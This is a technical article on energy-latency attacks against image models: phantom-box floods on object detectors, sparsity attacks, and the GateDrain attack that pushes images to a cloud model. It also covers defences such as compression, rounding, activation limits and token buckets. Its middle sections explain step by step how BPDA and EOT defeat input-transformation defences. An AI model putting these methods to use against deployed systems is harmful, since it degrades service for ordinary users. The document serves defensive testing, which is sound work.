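*Phantom Sponges* (2022) presents a single reusable change that adds such boxes to images while preserving the detector's original detections. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on small local devices. Gu and colleagues say it can make processing one image take up to ten times as long.

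Adding candidate boxes increases a detector's total running time by a much smaller factor than it increases the box count, because suppression is only part of the detector's work. Gu and colleagues report that the most aggressive version of Groundswell, an attack presented by Xia, Gao and Shi in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, raised the number of candidates 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

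### The EVADE study

Monteuuis and colleagues, in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested whether these attacks matter in practice. Their framework, EVADE, covered four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, and 15 YOLO detectors. They also tested three defences, including JPEG compression.

Gu and colleagues describe all three defences as successful, since each removed all four attacks' effect on the number of boxes left after suppression. Operators should still check the result on their own detector, because an attack crafted on one version or size of YOLO didn't work on others.

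The result concerns the number of boxes left after suppression, but the running time depends mainly on how many boxes enter it. These numbers can differ greatly, as with the 8,000 boxes around one cat. By default, the software also keeps at most 300 of the remaining boxes. If compression cut the scattered phantom boxes from 8,000 to 400, the count would be 300 either way, even though suppression would take far less work.

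A return to the normal count is more informative. These attacks need many non-overlapping boxes, most of which would survive suppression, so compression probably removed most of them before suppression began. Confirming this would require counting the candidates or timing the detector.

The attacks may also add little delay for a defence to prevent. The study concludes that the extra time stayed within what the tested applications could tolerate. Gu and colleagues explain that the team measured suppression times with artificial numbers of boxes and calculated whether an attack could exceed limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. An attack could not exceed these limits when suppression ran on a GPU. On a CPU, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach 2 seconds, while those on YOLOv8, which passes fewer boxes to suppression, stayed below 500 milliseconds.

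The study used the published versions of the attacks, which don't account for compression. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if an attacker included JPEG compression when optimising the image.

### Why compression might help here but not against sparsity attacks

JPEG compression and 4-bit rounding barely weakened the sparsity attack and reduced clean accuracy by about 5 per cent. DefQ recovered most of the lost efficacy with a smaller drop in accuracy. No one has tested the same defence on both attacks under the same conditions, so the following explanations are inferences.

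The size of the change is probably part of the reason. DeepSloth could change each colour value by at most 0.03, while the sparsity attack in the defence tests had no such limit, and rounding can't undo large changes.

The bounded sparsity attack can change a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.9, while DeepSloth can change one by up to 1.66 (0.03 times the square root of 3,072). DefQ had some success against DeepSloth, whose changes may have been larger, so compression is worth testing against the bounded sparsity attack.

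The quantisation steps also differed. The sparsity test used JPEG at quality 85, where common software uses steps of about 3 to 36 for brightness. DefQ's steps run from 20 to 60, so it compresses broad patterns much more heavily, which may explain part of its advantage.

Another likely reason is that an early exit, like a predicted label, is a discrete outcome, so compression can restore it without removing all of the attack's change. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and an attack lowers an image's top probability from 0.95 to 0.15. If compression raises it to 0.91, the image leaves at its usual exit and the full saving in computation returns. If compression raises it only to 0.85, the image continues but may leave at the next exit. Against a sparsity attack, however, removing part of the change restores only part of the saving, as explained earlier.

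DeepSloth may also be unusually easy to disrupt, because it has to keep ten class probabilities nearly equal at every exit, and a small disturbance can raise one above the rest. A confident answer ends the computation even if it is wrong, which fits the earlier finding that attacks designed to cause mistakes often made these networks faster.

Phantom boxes complicate the idea that a single decision explains the difference. Compression appears to remove most of them, even though a phantom-box attack, like a sparsity attack, pushes thousands of separate values over a threshold, and each value that crosses it can add work.

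The difference may arise because an ordinary image produces few confident boxes, so the detector can lose many weak ones without missing real objects, while image classifiers may need their many small activations.

None of these explanations is evidence that compression would stop an attacker who plans for it. In the sparsity, DefQ and EVADE tests, the attackers didn't know about the defence. Qiu and colleagues also built their table from DeepSloth images, so their defence was designed against a known attack that didn't account for it.

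Two simple experiments would help separate the explanations. One is to apply DefQ's coarse compression to the bounded sparsity attack and count the activations that remain non-zero. If most of the extra activations disappear, the size of the change was probably the main obstacle in the 2020 test. If they persist, the number of separate neurons matters more. The other is to apply 4-bit pixel rounding to DeepSloth images, which would show whether DefQ's benefit depends on compressing patterns or simpler rounding is enough.

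## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

In the defence tests described so far, the attackers ignored the defence when crafting their images. Real attackers have no reason to do that. Rounding and JPEG compression are standard operations, so anyone who suspects that a service uses them can run them locally and optimise an attack against the defended model. Even if the operator keeps the exact setting secret, an attacker has only a few plausible ones to try.

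An adaptive attack of this kind has to overcome one obstacle, which can also make rounding look like a stronger defence than it is.

### Why rounding blocks gradients

A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding. At 4 bits, for example, 0.51 and 0.511 both become 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero for every pixel that isn't exactly on a rounding boundary, so a search that follows the gradient never changes the image.

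Rounding blocks the usual method of finding images that make the network do more computation, but such images still exist. If the attacker raises the pixel past the boundary at 0.53125, the network receives 0.5625 instead of 0.5, and the amount of computation may change.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Rounding causes it because the output changes in jumps. Random noise and random resizing cause it because the gradient changes with every run. Very long chains of computation can also cause it, because the gradient grows or shrinks on its way back to the input until it is useless.

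### BPDA: pretending that the rounding isn't there

BPDA (backward-pass differentiable approximation) is the method that Athalye and colleagues devised for steps such as rounding. An attack runs the network forwards to get a score and then works backwards to get the gradient. BPDA changes only the backward part:

1. Round the image and run the network on it, exactly as the defended system would.
2. Work backwards from the score through the network until the calculation reaches the rounding step.
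3. At that step, use the slope of a smooth function that resembles rounding.
4. Move the original, unrounded pixels in the resulting direction, keep the change within the limit, and repeat.

The simplest smooth function is one that leaves the pixel alone. A rounded pixel is close to the original, so the attacker pretends that the two are equal, which gives a slope of 1. Researchers call this the straight-through estimator. If g is the rounding and f is the score that the network produces, the attacker uses

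∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

This is the ordinary gradient of the undefended network, calculated at the rounded image.

In an invented example with one pixel, a confidence gate sends an image to the cloud if the margin between the top two probabilities is below 0.72. The attacker aims for a margin of 0.70 to be safe. Near this image, the margin is 0.80 − 5 · (z − 0.5), where z is the pixel value that reaches the network. The original pixel value is 0.51, and the attacker may change it by at most 8/255, or about 0.031.

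An attacker who doesn't know about the rounding raises the pixel to 0.52, calculates a margin of 0.70 and stops. But the defended system rounds 0.52 to 0.5, so the real margin is 0.80 and the image stays on the device. If the attacker accounts for the rounding but uses the true gradient, which is zero, the pixel stays at 0.51.

With BPDA, the attacker finds that the slope at 0.5 is −5 and raises the pixel by 1/255 at a time:

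| Step | Attacker's pixel | Pixel after rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.514 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.522 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.534 | 0.5625 | 0.49 |

The first five steps have no effect. The sixth takes the pixel over the boundary, and the margin falls far below the threshold. The attacker has changed the pixel by only 6/255, but the value that reaches the network has changed by 0.0625, twice the attacker's limit. Rounding therefore helps the adaptive attacker when pixels are near a boundary.

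The number of such pixels depends on the bit depth. At 5 bits, the levels are about 8 steps apart on the 255-step scale, so with a limit of 8 steps the attacker can move nearly every pixel to the next level in whichever direction helps. At 4 bits, the attacker can do this for about half of the pixels, and at 3 bits for about a quarter, but each of those pixels moves further because the levels are further apart.

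In a real network, the slope at the rounded image is only roughly right. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent, but that the errors average out well enough for the attack to succeed. They also found that the attack needs the real defence in the forward pass. When they used the smooth function in both directions, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who did this would stop at 0.52, like the oblivious one.

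Some defences need a different smooth function. Thermometer encoding, another way of quantising the input, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros that show whether its brightness exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A pixel of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. An attack its designers built for such discrete inputs left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50 per cent accuracy when no colour value could change by more than 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump at each threshold with a gradual slope in the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 1 per cent with half that change and to zero with the full change.

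### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Some defences add random noise or resize the image by a random amount. Any gradient the attacker calculates applies only to one random draw, and the next request will get a different one.

EOT (expectation over transformation) deals with this by averaging. At each step, the attacker draws several random versions of the defence, calculates the gradient for each and uses the average to update the image. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If four draws give slopes of −5, 1, −4 and −2 for a pixel, the average is −2.5, so raising the pixel's value lowers the score on average. An attacker who used only the second draw would have lowered the pixel's value instead. If the defence also involves rounding, the attacker uses BPDA within each draw.

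Athalye and colleagues used EOT against stochastic activation pruning, which sets some activations to zero at random, with odds that depend on their size. Its designers had tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. Using ten random draws at each of many steps, Athalye and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to 9 per cent when colour values could change by up to 0.015, and to zero at 0.031. Of the defences in that literature, this one is the most similar to activation thresholding, but it is random, and the attack was designed to cause wrong answers. The result shows only that zeroing activations doesn't by itself stop a gradient attack.

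### What happened to these defences in 2017 and 2018

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five input transformations, including the bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression that the 2020 sparsity tests borrowed. The strongest of the five kept accuracy above 60 per cent on attacked ImageNet photographs. Feature squeezing, also from 2017, combined bit-depth reduction with smoothing.

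Both defences failed quickly. Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that attackers who knew about feature squeezing could defeat it. In February 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke all five of the input transformations. They used BPDA with the straight-through gradient against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, EOT against random cropping and rescaling, and both methods together against two transformations that rebuild parts of the image. Their attack on the strongest of the five reduced accuracy to zero with the smallest change the original team had considered.

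The same study examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One of these defences resizes and pads the image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT, and accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to zero.

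Researchers still test input defences against attackers who do not know about them, though some now state this clearly when reporting results. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that decide where to click on a screenshot. On one model, JPEG compression and blurring reduced the success rate of its untargeted attack from about 75 per cent to below 21 per cent, but the paper warns that this does not establish robustness against an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

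### The GateDrain attack

*GateDrain*, from September 2026, contains the only published test found of BPDA and EOT against input defences where the attacker aims to raise cost. Gu and colleagues ran it on EdgeBoost, a public system with the small local model, confidence gate and large cloud model described earlier. EdgeBoost sorts small photographs from CIFAR-100 into a hundred classes.

The gate works on calibrated probabilities. The system divides the small model's raw scores by about 2.13 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the model less overconfident without changing its top answer. If m is the margin between the two largest probabilities, the image goes to the cloud when m is below 0.72. The attacker minimises

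L = max(m − 0.72 + 0.02, 0)

An image with a margin of 0.90 has a score of 0.20. Once the margin falls to 0.70, the score is zero and the attacker gains nothing by lowering the margin further. The extra 0.02 pushes the image safely past the threshold.

In the main test, Gu and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the small model, the calibration and the gate. The search started at a random point within the 8/255 limit around the original image and took 40 gradient steps of 1/255 each.

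Without a defence, the attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. Of the 537 test images the device would normally have answered, 536 went to the cloud. Attacks on two other gates, one using the top probability and the other entropy, also sent at least 99.9 per cent of images to the cloud.

Attackers with less access achieved less:

| Attacker | Sent to cloud before | Sent to cloud after |
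|---|---|---|
| Knows the small model and gate | 46.3% | 99.9% |
| Observes only where each request goes | 46.3% | 88.5% |
| Adds one fixed pattern to every image | 45.9% | 78.8% |
| Crafts images on a different small model | 46.3% | 69.4% |

The attacker in the second row doesn't need gradients. They add a random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 to the image, check whether the image went to the cloud, and try up to 30 patterns. They could tell from the response time, since the cloud model is much slower, but Gu and colleagues didn't test whether delays on a real network would hide the difference.

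The attack also changed about two-thirds of the small model's answers, but users would see few of these because the cloud model answers nearly all the attacked images. A separately trained cloud model was right on 82.4 per cent of the 999 images sent there, compared with 90.6 per cent of the untampered versions.

The extra cloud work can cause long delays for other users. Suppose that 50 requests arrive each second, 23 of them normally need the cloud, and the cloud can process 36.5. If an attacker controls half of the requests and sends all of those to the cloud, its load rises to 36.5 requests a second, its full capacity. In a simulation using measured processing times, the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary cloud requests rose 10.5-fold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. At 40 requests a second, it rose only 2.7-fold, because the cloud had more spare capacity.

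Gu and colleagues also varied the limit on the change. The attack sent 99.9 per cent of images to the cloud even with a limit of 0.5/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Random patterns had to change every colour value by 16/255 to send 90.9 per cent, so the attack succeeds much more because of the direction of the change than because of its size.

An attacker who can choose the image doesn't need to alter it. Nearly half of ordinary images already go to the cloud, so eight chosen at random will include at least one that does about 99 per cent of the time. Such an image has no perturbation for an input defence to remove.

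### How twelve input defences did against it

The team then placed twelve preprocessing settings in front of the small model, using the same 1,000 images and the 8/255 limit:

| Preprocessing | Settings tested | Method in the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 90, 75 and 50 | BPDA |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7, 6 and 5 bits per colour | BPDA |
| Median filter | 3 × 3 pixels | BPDA |
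| Feature squeezing | Bit-depth reduction and median filter | BPDA |
| Random noise | Standard deviation 0.5, 1 and 2 steps | EOT, 8 draws per step |
| Random resizing and padding | One setting | EOT, 8 draws per step |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. All the BPDA attacks used the straight-through gradient.

JPEG at quality 50 was the most effective setting against the oblivious attack, reducing the share of images sent to the cloud from 99.9 to 85.6 per cent. About 77 per cent of the images that the device would normally have handled itself still went to the cloud. Feature squeezing and random resizing reduced the share only to between 91 and 93 per cent. The paper plots the oblivious results for 7, 6 and 5 bits but does not give the numbers.

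The adaptive attacks restored the share to at least 99.8 per cent for every setting, including all three bit depths. The main results come from one random starting point per image, and two repeats with other starting points differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Preprocessing also made the system worse for ordinary users. The strongest settings reduced the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 percentage points. They also sent up to 7.5 percentage points more of those images to the cloud, because the model is less confident about degraded images. No setting improved accuracy on clean images. In the worst case, an operator would do about 16 per cent more cloud work for ordinary users and get almost no protection from an attacker who knows the defence.

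### How far the result carries

The result is strong evidence against using these twelve settings on this gate, but the test covers only one public system and an attacker with full access to the small model. The 8/255 limit was also generous to the attacker, since the undefended gate failed with one-sixteenth of that change. The paper reports no adaptive results for smaller limits. With a limit of 1/255 and 5-bit rounding, the attacker could move only about one pixel in eight to the next level in the useful direction, so the defence might work better.

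Qiu and colleagues conjectured that hiding gradients would protect DefQ from an adaptive attack. Gu and colleagues say the result challenges this, though they didn't test DefQ itself. JPEG at quality 50 is roughly as coarse, with steps of 10 to 121 for brightness in the standard table, compared with 20 to 60 in DefQ. The straight-through gradient was enough to defeat JPEG, so DefQ alone is unlikely to stop an adaptive attacker.

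It is harder to predict how much of its effect DefQ would lose. An attack on early exits has to keep the network's confidence low at up to 27 exits, while GateDrain has to narrow only one margin. Qiu and colleagues also had other gradient-hiding methods in mind, which GateDrain didn't test.

The test provides no direct evidence about activation sparsity or thresholding. The straight-through gradient works with any score the attacker can calculate from the network, so they could use it with the smooth count of non-zero activations. But a sparsity attack has to change thousands of activations, so it may recover less of its effect than an attack on a single gate.

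In the 2020 tests, rounding and thresholding barely weakened the sparsity attack, even though the attacker ignored both, so an adaptive attacker would have little to recover. Adaptive testing matters most for defences that did well against attacks that ignored them, such as DefQ and the compression of images with phantom boxes.

JPEG compression does not always remove phantom boxes, even when the attacker has not adapted to it. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that after compression, 55 boxes remained from the Overload attack on one YOLO detector, compared with 6 for a clean image, and 64 remained from another attack on a different YOLO version.

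There appear to be no other published adaptive cost attacks on systems defended by input quantisation or activation thresholding. According to the survey's summary of defences, none has been tested against an adaptive latency attacker, but the *GateDrain* test described earlier in the same survey is an exception. Zonghua Gu is the first author of both papers, so the survey's account of the test isn't independent confirmation.

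Two attacks described earlier come close to such a test. Baras and colleagues optimised theirs against models that quantise activations while running, but the quantisation was meant to save resources, not to defend the models. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used the straight-through method to choose which pulses to add or delete, and their attack made spiking networks do more work. This shows that the method can be used in cost attacks on targets other than confidence gates.

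### A test procedure

An operator can test rounding, thresholding or any similar defence in seven steps.

1. **Fix the claim.** Choose the cost measure, the hardware, the attacker's knowledge and the limit on the change before starting. Athalye and colleagues recommend claims specific enough for someone else to refute. One might be that no image altered by up to 8/255 uses more than 1.2 times the normal energy, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

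2. **Measure clean inputs with the defence off and on.** Record both cost and accuracy, and include the defence's own work. Use one set of images to tune the defence and another for the final results.

3. **Run the oblivious attack with the defence off and on.** This gives the best result that the operator can hope for. If the defence barely helps here, there is little point in continuing.

4. **Run an adaptive attack.** For rounding and JPEG, use BPDA with the straight-through gradient. For thresholding, use the score that counts activations above the threshold, and treat the threshold as an ordinary ReLU in the backward part. For anything random, average over at least eight or ten draws. Keep adding steps until the cost stops rising, because a real attacker can simply let the search run for longer.

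5. **Vary the limit.** Start at zero, increase it in small steps and finish with no limit. A defence may work against very faint changes and fail against slightly larger ones, which a test at one limit would miss.

6. **Attack without gradients.** Try random patterns, images crafted on another model and a search guided only by response time. Include unaltered inputs that happen to be expensive, such as flat images for sparsity and naturally uncertain ones for a gate.

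7. **Keep the worst result for each image.** If one attack costs most on some images and another on the rest, an attacker can use whichever works. Averaging each attack separately would understate the damage.

If the operator then changes the defence, the tester has to restart the adaptive attack from step 4 against the new version. A successful attack refutes the claim, but a failed one may only mean that the tester didn't find the right method.

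Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding gradients. They wrote them for attacks that cause wrong answers, but each has an equivalent in a cost test:

| Sign of hidden gradients | Equivalent in a cost test |
|---|---|
| One gradient step works better than many | A one-step attack adds more cost than a 40-step attack |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Images crafted on another model cost more than those crafted on the target |
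| Attacks fail even with no limit on the change | An unlimited attack can't match the cost of a flat image or an ordinary photograph |
| Random sampling finds what gradients miss | Random patterns raise the cost where the gradient attack does not |
| A larger limit doesn't help | Cost stops rising well below a level that other inputs reach |

In *GateDrain*, the attack on the undefended system stopped improving once the perturbation limit reached 0.5/255 because nearly every image was already going to the cloud, so the plateau wasn't a warning sign. For sparsity, possibly no image can reach the theoretical maximum, so the known input that requires the most computation is a better reference point.

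These signs can reveal a weak test, but their absence doesn't prove that the test was strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five checks as sufficient proof. They argue that the checks don't cover every case of obfuscated gradients, so a defence can pass all five and still fail against a stronger or better-tailored attack.

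The final report should convert the cost of the affected part into the cost of the whole system. If that part normally takes a share f of the running time and the attack makes it A times slower, the survey by Gu and colleagues gives the overall factor as

1 + f · (A − 1)

One attack on the object tracker in a driving system made tracking about 454 times slower but the whole camera pipeline only about 28 times slower. If the pipeline's stages run one after another and only tracking slowed down, then tracking normally took about 6 per cent of the total time.

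The report should also give absolute figures alongside ratios, because a ratio alone can make a harmful defence look useful. In *GateDrain*, the undefended system sent 46.3 per cent of clean images and 99.9 per cent of attacked ones to the cloud, a ratio of 2.16. Suppose a preprocessing setting raises the clean share to 53.8 per cent, while the adaptive attack sends every image to the cloud. The ratio falls to 1.86, but only because the system now sends more clean images to the cloud.

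## Limiting the cost directly

Rounding and thresholding are meant to undo the attacker's change so that a crafted input no longer causes extra work. If testing shows that they fail, the operator can instead limit the work that any input may cause.

An operator can measure how much computation known attacks still cause, finding for example that images from one published attack now take 1.2 times the normal amount, but a better attack can make that measurement out of date. A fixed limit, such as allowing no more than 420 non-zero activations to leave a layer, holds for every possible input as long as the software or chip enforces it. An attacker whose inputs reach the limit may still be able to do harm, by making the network's answers worse or by crowding out other users.

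### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training can only reduce the extra computation caused by known attacks. Krithivasan and colleagues crafted sparsity attacks from training images, added them to the originals and retrained the network. They hoped that attacked images would then produce as many zeros as clean ones. The defence was about as weak as thresholding and rounding, although they plot the result without giving separate figures. As in their other tests, the attacker did not adapt to the defence.

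Retraining adds no work when the network is in use, but making the attack images for it can be slow. Each image took 0.41 minutes to make for the better CIFAR-10 network, so attacking all 50,000 training photographs at that speed would take one graphics card two weeks. At 20 minutes per image, ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take about 49 years, so a defender could use only a small sample.

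Results on other systems are mixed. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that adversarial training failed to protect language models with early exits. *GateDrain* mentions a 2025 method that restored the speed of object detectors under attack.

### Planning for an image with no zeros

The simplest way to set a bound is to assume that skipping zero activations never saves time. The operator times the network with every activation non-zero, for example by feeding artificial values to each layer, and buys enough hardware for that case. Skipping should stay switched on during the test, because its bookkeeping can make fully dense data slower to process than on a chip without skipping.

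Suppose that a typical image takes 20 milliseconds to process and one with no zeros takes 50, matching the 2.5-fold ceiling calculated earlier. Planning for the worst case instead of for typical images reduces the rate an operator can promise from 50 images a second to 20, but no image can then cause a missed deadline.

Krithivasan and colleagues object that such over-design essentially loses the benefits of sparsity. Sparsity no longer reduces the hardware the operator has to buy, but ordinary images still use less energy. They also leave the chip free for 30 of every 50 milliseconds, and the operator can use that time for non-urgent work.

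Planning for the worst case is most attractive where skipping computation saves little. For ResNet-18 in the original sponge experiments, allowing about 15 per cent more energy would cover the worst case.

The same approach works for a confidence gate. In the *GateDrain* example, the operator would need 37 per cent more server capacity to handle every request going to the cloud, bringing the total to what a service with no small model would need.

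### Keeping a fixed number of activations

Activation thresholding keeps every activation above a chosen size, however many there are. The operator could instead keep only the k largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so that no input could produce more than k non-zero activations per layer.

The table applies this rule to the invented layer of 1,000 neurons used earlier, with k set to 420. The threshold column uses the same assumptions as before about which activations a threshold would remove.

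| Non-zero activations | No defence | Threshold | Largest 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Attacked image | 647 | 399 | 420 |
| Attack that allows for the threshold | 647 | 522 | 420 |
| Highest possible | 1,000 | 1,000 | 420 |

With the fixed count, the worst image costs 1.05 times as much as the clean one, and the clean image is unaffected. A threshold removes small activations from every image, whereas a limit set slightly above the normal count affects only unusually dense ones, so the limit should reduce accuracy less. This is an inference, because Krithivasan and colleagues did not test a fixed count, and an operator would need to measure the loss on their own network.

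The choice of k depends on how much sparsity varies across clean images. On one small classifier, it varied by only about 6 per cent across 500 images, which suggests a tight limit might be harmless there, although sparsity may vary more in individual layers than in total.

A limit on non-zero activations works less well for larger photographs. On ResNet-18, the average photograph made 59.2 per cent of activations non-zero, while the 100 densest averaged 68.0 per cent. A limit that does not affect those 100 photographs still lets an attacker raise the number of non-zero activations 1.15-fold. The nearly flat images raised it only 1.20-fold without any defence, so the limit would barely help against them.

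An attacker who knows about the limit can't add more work, but may be able to create activations large enough to displace the ones the network needs. The attack would then cause mistakes instead of delay.

Enforcing the limit also takes more work than thresholding. With a threshold, the chip can pass each value on immediately, but to find the k largest values it has to finish computing the layer and rank the results. The operator has to count this work as part of the defence's overhead.

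A limit on the whole layer may not limit the running time either. Suppose a chip has 16 parallel lanes that each receive 16 activations, and the limit keeps 128 of the 256. If the kept values are spread evenly, each lane has 8 and the batch takes 8 steps. If they all fall in half of the lanes, those lanes have 16 each and the batch takes 16 steps, the same as if there were no zeros.

Keeping at most 8 values in each lane would prevent this. But the chip would then discard a large activation in a crowded lane while keeping a small one elsewhere, which may reduce accuracy more than a limit on the whole layer would.

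### Monitoring sparsity

An operator can also watch for the attack. Krithivasan and colleagues suggest measuring latency or energy and alerting the user when it leaves the normal range, but note that this only detects the attack. In their survey, Gu and colleagues suggest that activation sparsity could serve as a warning signal.

False alarms would be a problem for a monitor that judges each image separately. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, the 100 densest of 50,000 ordinary photographs were slightly denser on ResNet-18 than the images crafted by the genetic search. An alarm set to catch the crafted images would therefore go off for roughly one ordinary photograph in 500. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would set it off about every 17 seconds on average, though the alarms would come in runs when the camera faced the sky or a wall.

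Averaging over many images is more reliable, and an attacker who wants to drain a battery has to keep sending attack images. But if only a tenth of the images come from the attacker, the average density on ResNet-18 rises only from 59.2 to about 60.0 per cent, and a change of scene could easily cause the same rise. A service with many users should therefore keep a separate average for each user.

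The monitor finishes counting non-zero values across all the layers only after the chip has done the work. Müller and Quiring found that flat images increase density mainly in the first few layers, so a system could count the non-zero values there and stop a suspicious run early. This would limit the computation spent on these images, but it would also reject legitimate pictures of the sky unless the operator could process them with less computation.

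### Putting the limit before the expensive step

A limit saves work only if the system applies it before doing that work. In object detectors, for example, the limit can easily be applied too late.

In the software that most YOLO detectors use, the max_det setting limits how many boxes the detector reports after non-maximum suppression, normally to 300. *Latency NMS Attacks*, the EVADE study, tested a lower limit as a defence. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that lowering max_det from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8.

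Setting max_det to 10 caps the number of detections returned at 10 whatever the attack does, so a low count doesn't show that the defence works. The running time depends on how many boxes enter suppression, as Chen and colleagues note, and max_det doesn't change that number.

Limiting the number of boxes that enter suppression reduces the work. YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000, so the largest possible number of comparisons is almost ten times lower in YOLOv8. The software also limits the number of boxes to 30,000 at this point, but neither model reaches that limit.

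The limit on reported boxes can still protect the next stage, which in a vehicle is often a tracker. A tracker follows objects from frame to frame by comparing each new detection with the objects found in earlier frames. Some newer detectors don't use suppression, so their own running time is almost constant, but an attacker can still flood the tracker with false detections.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a limit between the detector and the tracker that passes on only the detections with the highest confidence. They attacked two detectors that do not use suppression, RT-DETR and YOLO26, with a fixed pattern that changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The last column compares the time for detection and tracking with that for clean images.

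| Detector | Limit per frame | Clean detections kept | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

Avoiding an 8 per cent delay doesn't justify discarding 58 per cent of RT-DETR's normal detections. The limit could be more useful against a stronger attack. With changes of up to 32 steps, one combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline, but the team didn't test the limit against an attack of that strength.

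They also didn't measure whether the discarded detections included important objects, such as pedestrians. An attacker who knows the limit could give false detections higher confidence than real ones, so the tracker would receive mostly false objects while still running on schedule.

This limit applies to one frame at a time, but the tracker keeps objects in memory for a while after they disappear. With 10 detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, it could accumulate about 300 false objects. The operator would also have to limit the tracker's memory to bound its work completely.

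### Limiting requests to the cloud

With a confidence gate, a limit belongs between the gate and the cloud. A limit on all incoming requests would be too early, because the gate could send 23 of the same 50 requests to the cloud, or all 50.

*GateDrain* presents such a limit, called Bounded Escalation. Input cleaning failed against the adaptive attack on this gate, so Gu and colleagues let the attack fool the gate but limit the consequences. If the system refuses a cloud request, the user gets the answer that the small model has already produced.

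The main tool is a token bucket. Each cloud request uses one token, and the bucket refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. With b tokens at the start and r new ones per second, at most b + r·W requests can pass in W seconds. Bounded Escalation combines four rules:

- Each user has a bucket of 5 tokens that refills at 0.69 per second, which is 1.5 times a normal user's demand.
- Users who haven't logged in can join the queue only while fewer than 32 of its 64 places are taken.
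- Logged-in users go first, though they don't interrupt a job that has started.
- An optional shared bucket covers everyone who hasn't logged in. It holds 20 tokens and refills at 14.95 per second.

The shared bucket is necessary because attackers can open many accounts. In the main test, 25 attackers used 250 accounts to send a total of 25 cloud requests a second. Each account sent only one request every ten seconds, far below its personal limit. The shared bucket allows at most 917 requests in a minute, however many accounts there are.

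The test simulated a queue using processing times measured on a real GPU. Twelve of the 25 ordinary users had logged in. The delays are 99th percentiles, so 1% of ordinary cloud requests took longer.

| Policy | Delay, logged in | Delay, all ordinary users | Rejected, not logged in | Attackers' share of cloud jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% | 68% |
| Personal buckets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% | 69% |
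| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% | 68% |
| First three rules | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% | 69% |
| All four rules | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% | 59% |

The shared bucket cut the delay for ordinary users from 1.6 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but raised the rejection rate among those who hadn't logged in from 2.8 to 52.1 per cent. The delay figures cover only requests that reached the cloud.

The 13 ordinary users without a login send about 6 cloud requests a second and the attackers send 25, so 31 requests compete for about 15 tokens each second. The bucket applies the same limit to both groups, so it rejects about half of each group's requests, and the attackers still take most of the cloud's time.

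Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy for ordinary users would fall from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent, because more of them would get the small model's answer. They calculated this from the models' accuracy on clean images rather than from a test of the whole system.

The shared bucket alone does almost as well as all four rules together. In a shorter set of simulations, ordinary users waited 94 milliseconds with the bucket alone and 87 with all four rules, and the two designs rejected 51.9 and 51.7 per cent of requests from users without a login. The extra rules matter more when the operator refills the bucket faster. At 32 tokens a second, only about 1 to 3 per cent of requests from users without a login fail under either design, but logged-in users wait 1,623 milliseconds with the bucket alone and 76 with all four rules.

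The team also tested attackers who know the rules. These attackers varied the number of identities from 1 to 2,500, kept each one close to its personal limit, or sent requests in bursts to use up saved tokens. The delay for logged-in users stayed below 90 milliseconds, and the attackers' share never exceeded 59 per cent. Ordinary users without a login still lost between 20 and 52 per cent of their cloud requests, so the full design suits services that can ask most of their users to log in.
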